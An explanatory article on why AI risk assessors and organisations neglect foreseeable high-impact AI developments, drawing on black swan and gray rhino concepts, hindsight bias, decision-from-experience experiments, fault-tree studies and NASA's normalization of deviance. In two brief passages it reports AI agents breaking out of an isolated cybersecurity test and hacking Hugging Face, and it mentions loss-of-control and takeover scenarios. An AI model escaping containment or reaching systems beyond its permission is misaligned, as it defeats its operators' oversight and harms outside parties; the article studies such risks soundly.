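# Neglect of foreseeable high-impact AI developments in risk assessment and forecasting

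## What it means to neglect a foreseeable development

People can describe some developments in artificial intelligence (AI) years before they happen. A terrorist group might use an AI model to help it build a biological weapon, or an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might break into systems its operators never meant it to touch. Such events are rare or new, so there are few records to learn from, and they could do great harm. AI companies, forecasters and regulators all have to decide how much weight to give them. Critics argue that these groups give them too little. Others think the dramatic dangers already get too much attention at the expense of less dramatic ones, and some doubt that a single probability can express this kind of risk.

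A development is foreseeable if someone could have described it and given it a non-trivial probability using information available beforehand, even if nobody did. The probability need not have been high, since a 1% annual chance of a disaster is far from trivial.

### Black swans, grey swans, gray rhinos and predictable surprises

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, made "black swan" the common name for a shock that nobody foresaw. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, he defines such an event by three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but, as Taleb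 remarks, not for the perpetrators.

A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people can describe in advance. Taleb's *Glossary* to the same book gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples. People can take such events into account to some extent, but cannot work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely. Shackell, in *Could a ‘grey swan’ event bring down the AI revolution?*, implies some blame by describing grey swans as events for which we "don't (or won't) adequately prepare". Shackell's AI examples include attacks that use cheap open models and court rulings against training on other people's text. The first definition is more useful, because including failure to prepare would make every grey swan neglected by definition and leave nothing to investigate.

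People can predict quite a lot about a grey swan beforehand, as a premortem from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Co-author Stephen Casper explains this one in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The group chose an AI-enabled terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds close to those in some AI laws. Casper thinks the likely means are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks. The model involved would probably be either a poorly safeguarded commercial one or an "open-weight" one, which anybody can download and run, but the date and the culprit are unknown.

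Michele Wucker coined the term "gray rhino" for a threat that is likely, high-impact and visible, yet ignored. In *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?* (Jaye, 2017), Wucker says that such a threat will generally arrive sooner or later, and that people talk about it but do nothing. Wucker classed AI as an "unidentified" rhino at the time because little about its effects was clear beyond a huge disruption of job markets. Those effects have since become clearer. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), Ian Bremmer considers it nearly certain that AI will contribute to dangerous events such as ransomware attacks and market disruptions, and complains that talk of civilization-ending AI draws attention away from them. These risks fit Wucker's description of a gray rhino, though Bremmer does not use the term.

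Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study decision-making in organisations, put the emphasis on what leaders knew. A predictable surprise, writes Bazerman, in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate the event and its consequences. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, takes four traits from their book:

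- Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself.
- Members of the organisation realise that it is getting worse.
- Fixing it costs a good deal now and brings no immediate benefit.
- People keep to a status quo that still functions, and minorities with an interest in it obstruct change.

Bazerman and Watkins count September 11 as a predictable surprise, although Taleb counts it as a black swan. Bazerman cites a series of earlier warnings. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 the US government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven airliners at once and crash a light plane into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described lax screening at American airports. Bazerman concedes that no one knew terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington.

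Much of this disagreement depends on how specifically one describes the event. Nobody outside the plot could have named the targets, but "terrorists exploit weak screening and use an airliner as a weapon" was easily foreseeable. The same argument arose after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Louisiana's governor said that no one had predicted the levees would fail the way they did, but according to Irons, the Army engineers responsible for the levees had known about the threat of breaches since the early 1980s.

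Disputes about whether an AI development was foreseeable can also depend on how specifically it is described, since a critic can call almost anything foreseeable by describing it loosely, and an official can call almost anything unforeseeable by describing it exactly. A reasonable standard is whether the development could have been foreseen in enough detail to take a precaution. For example, sealing the cockpit doors of all planes flying in the United States, which Bazerman estimates would cost about $1 billion, did not require knowing an attack's date or target.

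### Omission, underweighting and inaction

"Neglect" covers three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Omission means that the assessor never listed the development as something to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades companies' safety policies, found that one policy left out several risks without justification, including persuasion and loss of control (AI systems acting beyond their operators' power to stop them). The gap may be explained by the company's criteria for including a risk, which required, among other things, a threat scenario that assessors could simulate and a harm that was either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of control that nobody yet knows how to simulate could fail these criteria however bad it might be, so omission need not come from carelessness. Maynard, in Future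 of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, finds leading AI companies "surprisingly diligent" at mapping risks, and asks how they choose which to prioritise.

An assessor underweights a development by listing it but setting its probability or severity too low for the evidence. Forecasters would do this if they considered whether AI would pass some hard test by a given year and gave it much poorer odds than the evidence supported. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) make nearly the same distinction between omission and underweighting when they classify surprises to governments. They call a surprise "perfect" if officials had not even considered the threat, and "significant" if officials had considered it but judged it impossible or very unlikely.

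The remaining case is inaction, where the assessor listed the development and took it seriously, but no proportionate response followed. The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test that year and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI code and data. That would count as inaction if the company had taken the possibility of escape seriously and still used an environment too weak to prevent it. Such failures need not be intentional; *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) attributes them to gradual drift in organisations under commercial and political pressure.

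Bazerman and Watkins have a similar scheme, in which leaders must recognise a threat, prioritise it and mobilise resources against it. These steps match the three kinds of neglect only loosely. A leader may rate a danger correctly and still put more urgent business first. Bazerman and Watkins would call this a failure to prioritise, but it counts here as inaction because the estimate was right. Different bodies can also fail in different ways over the same event. Bazerman thinks the Clinton administration recognised the threat of aviation terrorism and did not prioritise it, while the Bush administration later failed to recognise it.

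The three kinds of neglect are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Ikani and colleagues warn that decision-makers may unconsciously exaggerate how surprised they were, because surprise excuses them for not acting on a threat they had thought possible. Inaction then looks like omission, unless surviving records show that they had considered the threat.

### What a wrong probability costs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a standard definition that describes risk through its sources, the events that may follow, their consequences and their likelihood. Expected loss folds likelihood and consequence into one number by multiplying them:

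expected loss per year = annual probability × size of the loss

An AI-enabled cyberattack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An assessor who puts the chance at 0.1% would estimate the loss at $10 million a year, which is $90 million too low. The assessor would then reject a safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year, although it is worth buying at the true probability. The error changes the decision even though both probabilities could be described as "very unlikely". Underestimating the severity by a factor of ten would have the same effect.

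Such an error takes a long time to correct from experience. If the true chance of an attack is 1% a year, the probability of a decade without one is about 90%. If the chance is 0.1%, the probability is 99%. A decade without an attack is therefore nearly as likely under one estimate as under the other, and an assessor who is wrong by a factor of ten will usually appear to have been right.

An expected-loss estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that, in catastrophic AI risk, experts often contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Two careful assessors may therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold without either having made a demonstrable mistake. Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. Few people treat the two as equal when the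 larger loss would ruin them, which is why they buy insurance for more than its expected payout.

### Why an event does not prove neglect

Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 2% chance of happening, and every estimate is right. On average two of them will happen, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. Someone who looks only at a disaster that happened will probably call the 2% estimate a blunder.

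Hindsight bias makes this worse. Once people know an outcome, they tend to see it as more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed before. In the experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of an outcome at about 61% on average under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions. Those who switched from hindsight to foresight instructions lowered their mean estimate from about 59% to 49%, so people can apparently set aside some of what they know when asked.

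Hindsight bias does not always make outcomes seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' foreseeability ratings fell after they learned the outcome, but they also recalled their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. The memory shift is probably the bigger problem for judging AI forecasts, because it means that an expert's sincere memory of having seen something coming is weak evidence that they did, and a dated prediction is much better evidence.

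People also judge decisions by their results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey on decisions by physicians and patients, and found effects of 1.1 and 0.77 standard deviations, well above the original 0.53 and 0.21. Even participants who agreed that they should ignore the outcome were influenced by it. Ikani and colleagues therefore follow the political scientist Robert Jervis in distinguishing wrong conclusions reached through a sound process from mistakes that better collection and analysis of information would have avoided, and only these avoidable mistakes look like neglect.

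A charge of neglect has to survive three questions:

1. Could someone have described the development beforehand, in as much detail as a precaution would have needed?
2. Did the evidence available at the time support a higher weight than the assessor gave it?
3. Across many cases, do the errors lean one way?

People accused of failing to act on a development may have given it the right weight, so the charge depends on whether their response matched that weight. Ikani and colleagues would also adjust expectations for how hard the case was to diagnose, what expertise the analysts had and what other crises were competing for their attention.

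The question about many cases is the most useful for identifying neglect, because assessors who are merely imprecise will overrate some dangers and underrate others. It is also the hardest to answer fairly, partly because successful prevention removes cases from the record. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors the day before September 11. The attack never happens, the public sees an expensive nuisance, and the legislator loses office. Counting this warning as a false alarm would make the assessors of danger look too pessimistic. Errors about AI also tend to be correlated. If models improve faster than expected, dozens of forecasts may miss in the same direction for the same reason, and they should count as far fewer than dozens of independent mistakes.

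### How forecasters keep score

Testing whether forecasts lean in one direction requires numerical forecasts. Ikani and colleagues cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when a "fair chance" of success meant odds of only one in three but could be read as "likely".

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for questions with a fixed deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer, and the organisers score them afterwards. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 2% of the events to which they give a 2% probability occur. If 100 such events were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see ten or more of them occur less than once in ten thousand tries, so that result would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

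The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For rare events, the score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% can expect 0.00998. That difference would be too small to detect in any tournament, yet the same tenfold error left $90 million a year uncounted in the cyberattack example. A good Brier score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster handles grey swans well.

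Many forecasting questions about AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers and researchers use to score models. Benchmarks give forecasters something definite to predict, but they measure performance on a test rather than effects in the world. Companies rarely publish probabilities, but they do publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. A dated framework shows which risks a company had listed before an event, without relying on anyone's memory.

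## The view that people discount what they have not experienced

Psychologists have found one reason why assessors might give rare dangers too little weight. People learn about dangers partly from experience, and most people have not experienced a rare event. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a disaster may come to treat disaster as less likely than it is, even if nobody there is careless or dishonest. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory gambles and from studies of how people use lists of possible failures. None of the experiments described here involved AI, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to AI risk assessment.

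### Learning the odds by sampling

Most early experiments on risky choice told people the odds. Prospect theory, the leading account of such choices, holds that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether people also do this when they have to find out the odds for themselves.

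They offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind it. These students could click as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play for real money. Four of the six choices came out as follows:

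| Gamble containing the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

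The problem most like a decision about a safeguard offered students a choice between a small certain loss and a 10% chance of a large one. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 against 3, yet twice as many students accepted it after sampling its outcomes as after reading a description of it. Samplers also passed up rare prizes, so a greater willingness to take risks does not explain their choices. They chose as if rare events, good or bad, mattered less than their probability warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

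Much of the explanation is arithmetic. The median student drew only 15 times in all, or about seven times from each gamble. Someone who draws *n* times from a gamble misses an outcome of probability *p* altogether with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A person who draws 15 times has a 0.99^15, or 86%, chance of never seeing a 1% event. With seven draws the chance is 93%. In the experiment, 18 of the 25 students who sampled the option with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the prize.

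Small samples mislead even some of the people who see the event. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, they should see it twice on average. About 285 of them will see it exactly twice and 323 will see it more often, but 392 will see it once or never. Hertwig and colleagues found a larger share in their own data, where 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected accepted that gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The samplers seem to have responded fairly sensibly to what they saw, but their samples were a poor guide to the odds.

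Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, and those in the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest draws, so this habit reduces its influence even in a large sample. Hertwig and colleagues add that the habit could have this effect even on people who can state the probability accurately. So a company's experts might give a sound estimate of a danger and still make decisions as if it were smaller, which would be inaction rather than underweighting.

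Their everyday example is a dispute between doctors and parents over a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up the vaccine read that as many as 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors know the same statistics, but few have seen such a case in years of giving the vaccine. The two groups may disagree about vaccination because parents know of the side effects mostly from reading, while doctors have rarely seen them. In this case the doctors' experience may well be the better guide.

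### How well the gap has held up

Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap, and later work has confirmed it while disputing its cause. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants and found a robust gap, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when sampling error was close to zero.

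Critics think the effect is mostly statistical. Fox and Hadar suggested that people see rare events too seldom and would otherwise weigh them normally. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that sampling error does not fully explain the effect. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, however, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found in two reanalyses and three new experiments that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that people who learn by sampling in a typical study also have less reason to be confident, because they know only how often something happened in their sample, while people who read a description know the true probabilities.

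People will probably be too relaxed about a danger that has never occurred, whether the fault lies in their samples of experience or in how they weigh them. The dispute over the cause matters mainly for the remedy. If small samples are the main problem, reliable statistics should largely fix it, but nobody has reliable statistics on AI catastrophes.

A short run of clean releases, like the quiet decade in the previous section, is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a company has released 15 models without a serious incident, and that the releases are independent, with the same chance of an incident each time. If that chance were 18%, the company would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean record. At the usual 5% significance level, the record therefore rules out only chances above about 18%. In practice it rules out less, because each new model can do things the earlier ones could not,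 so its chance of an incident may differ.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

An incomplete list can also hide a danger. Engineers often analyse a system with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to divide 100 cases of a car failing to start among the branches of such a tree. The full tree had six branches for named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and one for all other problems. Some participants saw a version with three of the six named causes removed.

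*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later review by the same researchers, reports that students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "other". Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. They should have assigned those causes to "other", for a total of 46.8%, but they gave it only 14.0% and spread most of the missing share across the branches they could see. The battery's share, for instance, was 43%, up from 26% with the full tree.

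Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the shortened tree put 21.5% of failures under "other", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "other" and the students only about a sixth. The groups of mechanics were small, however (13 and 16 people). A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more knowledge of a field were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

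In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The same research found that people assigned about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. More detail within a branch made little difference, so mentioning a danger under its own heading may be enough.

The fault-tree result applies directly to risks that a policy omits. The previous section described one AI company's safety policy that left out loss of control and persuasion. A reader of that policy would probably concentrate on the risks it listed and worry too little about "anything else".

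The reason people do this is less clear. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is a large part of the reason, a respected organisation's risk list could mislead people more than an amateur's.

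### How unpacking changes a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general theory of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support *s*, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that the person has in mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

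judged P(H, A) = *s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

Unpacking, which means replacing a broad description with a list of the possibilities it contains, usually increases support. Suppose someone gives "a serious AI incident this year" a support of 2 and "no serious incident" a support of 8, and so puts the chance of an incident at 20%. If the same person is instead asked about a cyberattack, a biological attack or an agent that escapes control, each might have a support of 1. The estimate then rises to 3/11, or 27%, although the event is the same. Unpacking "no serious incident" instead would lower the estimate.

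Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 Stanford physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list added three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list assigned 50% to "none of the above", while those with the long list assigned a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

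The wording also affected treatment decisions. The researchers described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% said yes. When it also listed several more serious conditions, 32% did.

Unpacking a question can help forecasters avoid missing possibilities, but it can also lead them to overestimate each one. In another of the experiments, each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%, and each average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. Support theory predicts that an assessor who considers one vivid AI scenario alone will overestimate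 its probability. The same assessor will tend to underestimate scenarios left in the "other" category.

### Availability, scope insensitivity and normalcy bias

The availability heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) note that it often works, because common events are usually easier to recall, but that it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

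Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) told students and members of the League of Women Voters that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, then asked them to estimate deaths from 40 other causes. Participants estimated 564 deaths a year from tornadoes, when the recorded figure was 99, and 1,476 from diabetes, when it was 38,950. They also judged homicide about as common as death from stroke, which killed 11 times as many people. These estimates depend partly on the starting figure. When the researchers instead gave the figure of 1,000 deaths from electrocution, most estimates fell, some by a factor of five. The ranking errors are better evidence, and they closely matched the coverage in newspapers, which reported heavily on violent deaths and largely ignored diabetes.

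This experiment only partly supports the view that people discount what they have not experienced. Few participants can have lived through a tornado, but they overestimated tornado deaths because they had read about them. Availability leads people to neglect a danger when they have neither experienced it nor heard much about it. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study in which the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience". They could not readily imagine a flood that had never happened, and the worst recent flood seemed to limit the size of loss they worried about. Similarly, people buy much more earthquake insurance after a quake, then steadily less as memories fade.

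Scope insensitivity means caring too little about how large a loss is. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. An assessor who made risk decisions this way would give a disaster with a million victims little more weight than one with ten thousand, understating its relative severity almost a hundredfold. Hypothetical donations for birds are weak evidence about safety decisions, however. Professional assessors may also do better because they can calculate expected losses instead of relying on their feelings, so the bias is probably most harmful where nobody does that calculation.

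Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret signs of an emergency as something ordinary. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two of the researchers' accomplices sat in the room and ignored the smoke. Many of those who didn't report it later said they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and none had thought it was a fire. Latané and Darley were studying the influence of bystanders, and the high reporting rate among people who were alone suggests that the accomplices' calm kept many of the others from reporting the smoke. If so, an AI company may be slower to react to a strange test result when its competitors have seen something similar and carried on.

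### Two arguments about catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought many of these findings together in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He starts from the flood studies, which found that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring it far below its fair price. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which encourages people to take fewer precautions and build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage can rise. Yudkowsky concludes that people tend to treat the small hazards they remember as an upper limit, when they should extrapolate from them to larger ones. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so on this argument people are likely to underestimate it.

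Yudkowsky also suggests in the chapter that people seem to enter a "different mode of thinking" about losses larger than those of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 25 to 50 million people, or the Second World War, which killed about 60 million. Those who would never hurt a child may remark that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. This is an observation about conversations, not an experimental result. It goes further than scope insensitivity because it suggests that people stop applying their ordinary values to the loss.

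Yudkowsky's chapter also covers a bias that can lead people to overestimate a risk rather than neglect it. In the conjunction fallacy, a detailed story seems more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. A critic of AI companies could therefore overestimate the chance of a favourite disaster story while underestimating the chance that some disaster will happen.

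Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, extends the argument to politics in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the familiar tragedy of the commons, many people each gain by overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery, until it collapses. Such problems recur, so societies can learn from experience how to manage them. Wiener applies the new name to rare, extreme catastrophes, where there may be no earlier case to learn from and no second chance. Three forces lead people to neglect them:

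- **Unavailability.** Nobody remembers an example, so the danger does not come to mind and voters do not demand action.
- **Mass numbing.** People's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims, and may even shrink as the number grows.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of lawsuits or lost elections does little to deter those responsible for a catastrophe that could bankrupt them or destroy the institutions meant to punish them.

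Underdeterrence can lead a company to underinvest in preventing a catastrophe even if the company estimates its likelihood perfectly, because the company would never pay for most of the damage. Wiener's account is therefore broader than the psychological one and closer to a theory of why people fail to act.

Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, is the strongest reason to act early. Wiener also predicts that experts will be more alarmed than the public about catastrophes without precedent, although the public is often more alarmed than experts about dangers it has seen or heard a lot about. Precautions still need careful analysis, because a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

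AI fits this description only in part. A takeover by an uncontrollable system would have no precedent, but many lesser AI failures have happened, including the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment described in the previous section. People can learn from these incidents. But the flood-plain residents Kates studied had learned from past floods mostly to expect the next one to be as high as the last, and AI developers could similarly conclude from a series of contained incidents that future ones will be contained too.

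### From gambles to AI

The students at the buttons did not know a rare outcome existed until they drew it, whereas anyone who works on AI safety has read about biological attacks and runaway agents. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk. AI experts learn from both, and the gambling experiments suggest that the two will often have opposite effects on their judgments of risk.

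When people have both a description of a risk and experience of it, the experience can quickly come to influence their choices more. In one experiment, participants read that they could either lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, then chose repeatedly, seeing the result each time. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds most favoured the gamble, even though the description had not changed. People may similarly give less weight to a written warning about an AI system after using it for a few weeks without incident.

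Whether the psychology predicts too much or too little weight therefore depends on what the assessor is relying on:

| What the assessor relies on | Predicted error | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short personal record without the event | Too little weight | Samplers' choices in Hertwig and colleagues |
| A written description with a stated small probability | Too much weight | Readers' choices in the same experiment |
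| One named scenario without a stated probability | Estimate too high | Heart attack prognoses in Redelmeier and colleagues |
| A list that leaves the danger under "other" | Too little weight | The shortened fault trees |
| A warning followed by a long quiet period | Too much weight at first, then too little | The repeated choice between losses |
| A recent, well-publicised incident | A jump in weight that fades | Earthquake insurance purchases |

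The predictions describe typical people in experiments, and applying them to AI requires further assumptions. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability of 20% or less as rare, and the smallest they tested was 2.5%. Many of the AI dangers that worry assessors have much lower estimated probabilities. The sampling argument grows stronger as events get rarer, since people miss them more often, but readers may not overweight tiny stated probabilities in the same way. The gambles also paid pennies, and assessors who deliberate for months with colleagues may correct some errors that a student makes in a few minutes.

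The experiments that found overweighting also gave participants probabilities they knew were correct, but reports on AI risk often describe a danger without giving a probability, or give one that other experts dispute. Readers can respond with alarm or dismiss the danger as speculation, and the gambling experiments do not settle which is more likely. Slovic and colleagues saw both responses to nuclear power. They thought that vivid, easily imagined accidents could increase the public's fears, while experts could be too confident because they overlooked failures they had not imagined. They also warned that an engineer who described every improbable way buried nuclear waste might escape could leave an audience more worried than before. Critics who believe that dramatic AI dangers get too much attention rely on related ideas, such as probability neglect and availability cascades.

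The experience account can explain both overestimates and underestimates of risk, so its supporters can fit it to either error after the fact. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand what the assessors had seen and read. If the account is right, engineers who use AI systems every day without trouble would give rare failures less weight than colleagues who mainly read about them, even when both have the same statistics. Companies would tighten precautions after an incident and relax them during quiet periods, whether or not the underlying risk had changed. Neglect would be worst for developments that appear on no list and have no smaller precedent. If assessors consistently underweighted dangers that were on their lists, in the news and discussed every week, that neglect would need a different explanation.

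## The view that organisations see dangers and do not act

A company can neglect a danger that its staff have listed, read about and discussed for years. Sociologists who study disasters often blame the organisation more than any individual's judgment. Some members understand the danger, but deadlines, reporting lines and the division of work keep the organisation from acting on what they know. If this account is right, better forecasts would help less than one might hope, because someone in the organisation may already have a good one.

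### From failures of foresight to the *Challenger* launch

Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) traced large disasters to "failures of foresight", in which people overlooked early warning signs because of shared beliefs about what was hazardous and how to avoid it.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later fail catastrophically. Complexity means that parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and tight coupling means that one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. If he is right, people can predict that some combination of small faults in a nuclear plant will eventually cause an accident, even though nobody could list every combination.

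How much of this is unforeseeable is disputed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew about the hazards at Chernobyl and Bhopal well beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures stopped them from acting. Yet they also agree with Perrow that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both claims can be true if the people who knew about the hazard could not change the design, which is roughly what happened at NASA.

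On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters, could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

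Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had seen erosion on the shuttle's O-rings for years and had documented it openly. But the shuttles kept coming back, and people at NASA came to treat each safe return as more evidence that it was safe to fly. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan thought the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, after years of the organisation giving them reasons to believe it. She did not think they had coldly traded lives against the schedule.

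The case is hard to classify. The engineers had identified the danger and rated it highly, so an outsider sees inaction by NASA. But the managers, who also knew about the danger, underweighted it. The kind of neglect an organisation commits can therefore depend on whose knowledge counts as the organisation's.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Emilio Barkett and three co-authors apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

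**Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof. NASA once required its staff to show that a flight was safe. After repeated schedule delays, those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that competition among a few AI companies, and between the United States and China, has caused the same reversal, making safety tests that might delay a release look like obstacles.

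They support this mostly with other writers' arguments about an AI race. A 2026 interview study of developers who build AI agents offers more direct evidence. Reducing risks competed with product goals, and of 35 developers, 22 cited engineering costs and 15 cited limited ownership of risks. The answers about cost prove little by themselves, since every safeguard costs money and a company may rightly decide that one is not worth it. Limited ownership is more worrying because if no one is responsible for a risk, perhaps no one will weigh it.

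**False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues, each model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing made a similar argument to regulators about a new subsystem on the 737 MAX, pointing to its successful use in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. An AI company that judges a new model by its predecessor's record could make the same mistake.

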